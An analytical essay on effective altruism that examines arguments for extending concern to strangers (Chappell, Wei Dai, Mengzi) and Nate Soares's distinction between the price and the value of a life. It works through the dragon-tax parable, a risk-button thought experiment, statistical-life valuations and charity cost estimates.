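Chappell, the philosopher who defends abstract benevolence, offered a more ambitious answer, which he calls levelling up. He argues that as we get to know someone, we discover reasons to care about them that don't seem to depend on their relationship to us, so those reasons must have been there before we met. Our indifference to strangers is therefore a kind of ignorance, and the sensible way to correct it is to assume they are as worth caring about as the people we know.

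Wei Dai thought Chappell's argument got the psychology wrong. Fathers care more about their own children, even ones they have never seen, than about other people's, as we would expect if natural selection favours helping relatives. Many married couples also care less about each other each year, even as they get to know each other better. Chappell replied that he was inferring that what we appreciate in the people we know best is probably there in others too. He wasn't trying to explain every emotion or claiming that we can raise our feelings all the way.

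Wei Dai then asked what share of the people you know you would instinctively save from drowning before a stranger who was slightly closer. Chappell said perhaps 90–99%. Wei Dai had meant the question to show that knowing someone has only a weak effect, and concluded that the two of them were psychologically different. But even Chappell's figure can't settle the dispute, because you might save a colleague first out of loyalty rather than because you have seen how valuable they are.

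We also choose our friends partly because we like them, so what we find in them may not be typical. Chappell can answer this because he is open to the view that simply being a person makes someone worth caring about. But on that view, getting to know people better is no longer the main evidence that they are worth caring about.

In his last challenge, Wei Dai imagined a machine that could make you care far more about humanity as a whole, make you care less about strangers you come across, or leave you as you are, and asked whether most people would choose the first. His opponent expected most to refuse any change because altering your brain is frightening, but was very confident that practically nobody would choose to care less. That seems likely, and it would be easy to ask people. Their answers would show whether most of us want to care more or less, but not how much more or less.

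### From the ox to the people

The idea of starting with those nearby and working outwards is much older than effective altruism. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, traces it to Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE. Mengzi thought that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and that benevolence grows from reactions like this.

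Mengzi once advised King Xuan of Qi, a despot who doubted that he could care for his people. Mengzi reminded him of an ox the king had seen on its way to be sacrificed. The king couldn't bear its frightened look, so he spared it and had a sheep killed instead. Mengzi told him that if he could feel for an ox, he could care for his people.

Schwitzgebel contrasts this with the Golden Rule, where you consider how you would want others to treat you. In Mengzi's approach, you start from concern you already have for somebody else, notice that a more distant person is similar in the ways that matter, and extend the concern to them. Soares uses both approaches. His question about possible friends and his exercise with the puppy work like Mengzi's example of the ox, while in the trolley contract you imagine yourself in other people's places.

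Wei Dai's problem comes up here too. King Xuan could have become consistent by having the ox killed as well as the sheep. Schwitzgebel notes that a person who wanted only consistency could get it by caring less about those nearby. Mengzi avoids this because he starts by trusting the king's compassion. He also never asks for equal concern, since Confucians expect people to love their families most.

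There is some evidence that extension persuades people to give. Schwitzgebel and his collaborators showed each online participant one of 90 arguments for charity, then let them donate from a surprise bonus. Those who read one of the six arguments that extended concern from near to far gave an average of $3.86 out of $10, against $3.38 for the others. The eight arguments that asked readers to imagine other perspectives did no better than the rest. A coder identified the six only after the experiment, so the result is tentative. The most successful of the 90 also included a version of Soares's story, that we evolved in small groups suspicious of outsiders and don't have to act that way now.

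The winner of an earlier round, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, was about trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds children. A $25 donation can prevent this blindness. Most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight if they could afford it. To justify giving the $25, they need only agree that a stranger's child matters more than a thousandth as much as their own.

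## "The value of a life": what a life costs and what it is worth

The parents in the trachoma argument would pay $25,000 for something that costs $25. In *The value of a life*, Soares argues that people confuse two similar figures when they talk about saving lives: the price of a life, which is what it costs to save one more life now, and its value, which is what the life is worth in itself. He thinks a low price is no reason to value a life less.

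Soares refers readers to the blogger Scott Alexander, who he says better explains why donors need a price at all. In *Efficient Charity*, Alexander (2010) compares giving with packing for an Arctic expedition on a small budget, where buying a hand-made scarf may leave too little money for a warm coat. Donors rarely think this way. About 11,000 people gave £550,000 to keep the painting *Blue Rigi* in a British museum. Alexander estimates that the same money would have saved about 1,200 lives if spent on sanitation in African villages. He thinks most of the donors would have agreed that the lives mattered more. In *Dead children currency* (reposted in 2023), he proposes quoting prices in children's lives, so that buyers notice what else their money could do.

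### The dragon's tax

Soares makes his own case with a story. Some villagers who never grow old live in peace until a dragon demands a yearly gold tax proportional to each person's age and threatens to eat anyone who can't pay. The villagers dig with their bare hands and neglect their food and shelter. The dragon eats ten of them in the first year and fifty in the second. In the third year they look after themselves and make picks and shovels, and lose a hundred. In the fourth they lose two. The dragon then makes the tax rise exponentially with age.

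The village eventually becomes a civilization. Some people write books or make films, but only when the boost to morale and productivity saves more lives than working in the mines would. Old people go willingly to the dragon when keeping them alive would mean two other people die. By now the citizens can calculate exactly what it costs to save one more person, which is about the price of a thousand cinema tickets.

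Alice concludes that a life is worth the pleasure a thousand people get from a blockbuster. Bob calls this nonsense, because he would choose his mother's life over a thousand viewings. Soares thinks each is half right. Alice has the correct exchange rate but the wrong explanation for it. If a thousand tickets cost as much gold as it takes to save one person, the villagers should buy them only if the audience then produces enough extra gold to save at least one person. She is therefore comparing lives with other lives. The rate would be the same if everyone found the films slightly boring but worked harder afterwards.

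Bob is right that his mother's life is worth more than the films. But if he cancelled them to save her, at least one other person would die because of the lost gold.

Economists call this kind of exchange rate a shadow price. If *L*(*G*) is the largest number of people the villagers can keep alive with *G* units of gold, then one more life costs about 1/*L*′(*G*) in gold, where *L*′(*G*) is the number of extra lives per extra unit of gold. A higher tax or a better shovel can change that figure, but what people think of Bob's mother can't. If the dragon went away, extra gold would no longer save anyone from it and a life would no longer trade against a thousand tickets, but the villagers would still do almost anything to save each other.

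Nick Bostrom published a dragon story about death, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, in 2005. His dragon stands for ageing and demands people, and much of the story is about how a society persuades itself to accept this before it builds a missile to kill it. Soares doesn't name Bostrom, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that he borrowed the idea. Soares's dragon accepts gold, so a life in his story has a price.

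### Ten dollars to press a button

Soares then imagines a button that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a randomly chosen person. Many people say they wouldn't press it for any amount of money. He says you should press it for $10 and give the money to a charity that saves lives. If saving a life costs $5,000, the arithmetic is:

- $10 for a one-in-a-million risk is $10 ÷ 0.000001 = $10 million per life lost
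- $10 given to the charity saves 10 ÷ 5,000 = 0.002 lives on average
- 0.002 lives saved against 0.000001 lost is a ratio of 2,000 to 1

Half a cent of the $10 would be enough to break even. Someone who refused $1 million would give up the chance to save 200 people in order to avoid a one-in-a-million risk to one person.

The $10 million doesn't mean anyone would sell their life for that amount. In *The price of life*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter values a one-in-a-million risk of dying at $12 but adds that nobody may kill them for $12 million. This is consistent, because money is no use to the dead.

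Soares says the button should worry you less than a year of driving, which he estimates has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing somebody. That is the same risk as pressing the button 100 times. His estimate is about right for the United States, where 39,254 people died on the roads in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*. The country had 240 million licensed drivers that year, according to FHWA's *Our Nation's Highways 2026*, or about one death for every 6,100 drivers. Those deaths include drivers who killed only themselves, so Soares's figure would match if about three in five of the dead were somebody other than the driver at fault. American drivers averaged 13,735 miles in 2024, so by his estimate one press is as dangerous to others as driving about 137 miles.

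### What a life costs in 2026

Soares puts the price of a life at a few thousand dollars in poor countries and a few million in rich ones. The lower figure still holds. GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) estimates that its 2022–2024 grants to four top charities saved lives for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (malaria nets) each. A net costs about $6 to deliver, but most children who sleep under one would have survived anyway, so it takes roughly 900 nets to save a life.

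These figures are averages, but what matters to a donor is the cost of saving the next life. GiveWell gives the example of a charity that could save 200 people with its first $1 million, by handing out nets where malaria is worst, and 250 more with another $2 million elsewhere. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000 per life. At that price, pressing the button saves 1,250 lives for each one lost.

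The figure for rich countries is less clear. One reader of the essay asked where the few million came from, and others suggested looking at what government agencies call the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains the idea with 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.

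This figure reflects what people will pay to make themselves slightly safer, and agencies use it to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost. Despite its name, it is neither the price nor the value of a life in Soares's sense. In a passage quoted in *The price of life*, Peter Singer warns that people often give the same answer for reductions in risk of very different sizes. This is scope insensitivity again, and it makes the result of the multiplication look more precise than it is. The EPA relies mostly on other evidence, since 21 of the 26 studies behind its standard figure compared wages with job risks.

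The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, up from $9.4 million for 2014, the year before Soares's essay. In *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, Kearsley (2026) gives $14.1 million for the Department of Health and Human Services, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. So "a few million" was rather low for the United States even in 2015. It fits Britain better. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion noted that British drug approval bodies aimed to spend no more than £30,000 per year of healthy life, which comes to £1.5 million for 50 years.

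By the American figures, $10 is no longer enough for pressing the button, and the payment should be about $14. But this matters only if the money can't save lives more cheaply elsewhere. With $14.1 million, GiveWell's charities could save about 2,600 to 4,000 people at their average costs.

An agency can also decline to use a price. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* that the EPA would stop calculating the monetary value of lives saved when it sets rules on fine particles and ozone, because it considered its past estimates too uncertain. The agency replied in a statement, printed in The Republic, that it still considers and values the effects on health. An agency can value something without pricing it, but a rule's costs are still in dollars. Officials who put no figure on the deaths a rule prevents will find it hard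 to say whether it costs too much, and may end up treating those lives as if they were worth nothing.

### Killing one to save two thousand

The button calculation counts a death you cause the same as a death you fail to prevent. Many people think killing is worse. We imprison someone who poisons a child, but not someone who spends $5,500 on a holiday instead of malaria nets. The person who dies when you press the button would have been fine if you had left it alone, and has a complaint against you that a child with malaria doesn't.

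A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] One Life Against the World*, another LessWrong discussion, worried that adding up lives would commit us to killing people whenever doing so saved more lives. Someone replied that most utilitarians would still refuse to kill a taxi driver for his organs, because bad things happen when people don't trust doctors. But the person replying accepted the general principle, which is what the commenter had objected to.

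Soares barely discusses this. He says that some people defend their intuitions with "some strange version of ethics" in which saving the most lives with the money available isn't right, "for convoluted reasons". This is too dismissive, because the view that killing is worse than letting die is common and easy to state, and you can hold it without believing that lives are priceless. You could still give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar, and would object only to killing somebody to raise the money.

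Still, the numbers strongly support his view. Even if you think killing is 100 times worse than letting die, pressing the button comes out ahead by 20 to 1. Pressing it is also easier to defend than taking the taxi driver's organs, because you get the $10 whether or not anyone dies.

To justify refusing to press the button however many lives the donation would save for each one lost, you need a rule against imposing even tiny risks of death on other people. Such a rule seems to forbid driving 137 miles. A good reply is that nearly everyone at risk from traffic also benefits from roads, whereas the button's victim probably gains nothing from your donation. The difference is clearer at a larger scale. If a factory's pollution killed one person on average for every $10 million it made, few of us would excuse it because the owner gave all the money to malaria charities, even though each $10 million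 would save 2,000 people. Soares could answer that we should excuse it, but he would need to argue for that.

### A thousand suns

Other people accept the button and draw the opposite conclusion, that lives were never worth much. Putting any finite value on a life can lead people to this conclusion. *Is valuing life undervaluing it* points out that any such value equals that of some vast number of rolls of toilet paper. Soares's example is a few million people each drinking a can of soda.

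Soares asks these people to imagine a future without scarcity, in which humanity might "tear apart a thousand suns" to prevent one untimely death. He says that a life already has the value it will have then, and calls the gap between a thousand dollars and a thousand suns a direct measure of how bad things are now.

But what people will pay depends on how rich they are. Kearsley projects that the value of a statistical life will rise from $14.1 million in 2026 to $15.6 million in 2035, after inflation, because he assumes it grows in step with earnings. People will have more money by then and each dollar will matter less to them, so the higher figure doesn't mean a life will be worth a tenth more in itself.

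The same applies to suns. A civilization that owned 100 billion stars, a low estimate for our galaxy, would give up a hundred-millionth of them if it spent a thousand to save this one person. A hundred-millionth of what the world produces today, roughly $110 trillion a year, is $1.1 million. American agencies already value a single life at far more than that, so the willingness to give up a thousand suns may mainly reflect how little each sun would be worth to such a civilization.

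One reader, who agreed with almost everything else in the essay, doubted that anyone should ever give up suns to save one life, because the same suns could support trillions upon trillions of people in excellent conditions for billions of years. The reader allowed a few exceptions, such as a vast mind running on a star-sized computer, or a symbolic rescue like that of the stranded astronaut in *The Martian*. Otherwise, the reader thought, we will always have to choose whom to help.

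Soares's villagers would probably agree, since they won't save one person if doing so means losing two. He says he doesn't know how a future civilization will weigh preserving lives against improving or creating them, so he could decide that the trillions of people who would otherwise never exist don't count against the rescue. But if the suns could instead save even two people who were already alive, the villagers' rule would forbid using them to save one.

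The gap is also a poor measure of how bad things are. If a new vaccine cut the cost of saving a life from $5,000 to $500, the gap would grow even though the world had improved. The number of people who die for lack of a few thousand dollars seems a better measure.

Price and value still differ. Tap water costs almost nothing, but someone dying of thirst would give everything they own for a glass of it. In the same way, the price of a malaria net is not evidence of what the child who sleeps under it is worth.

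### What Soares asks of readers

Soares writes that most readers who want to help can do so by "purchasing lives wherever they are cheapest", which in practice means giving to highly effective charities. GiveWell cautions that the charity with the lowest average cost isn't necessarily the best choice, because its next project may cost more or already have funding.

He also tells them to look after themselves first, as the villagers learned to do in their third year. The villagers justify food, rest and even films by the lives these save, which would be a harsh rule for anyone to live by. His own advice is gentler. He says we should care about the lives we live as well as the lives we save, that any small amount of money or effort is well spent, and that pledging 10% of your income deserves great acclaim. He would rather people joined "filled with hot fury or cold resolve" than gave out of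 guilt, which he also discourages in *On caring*.
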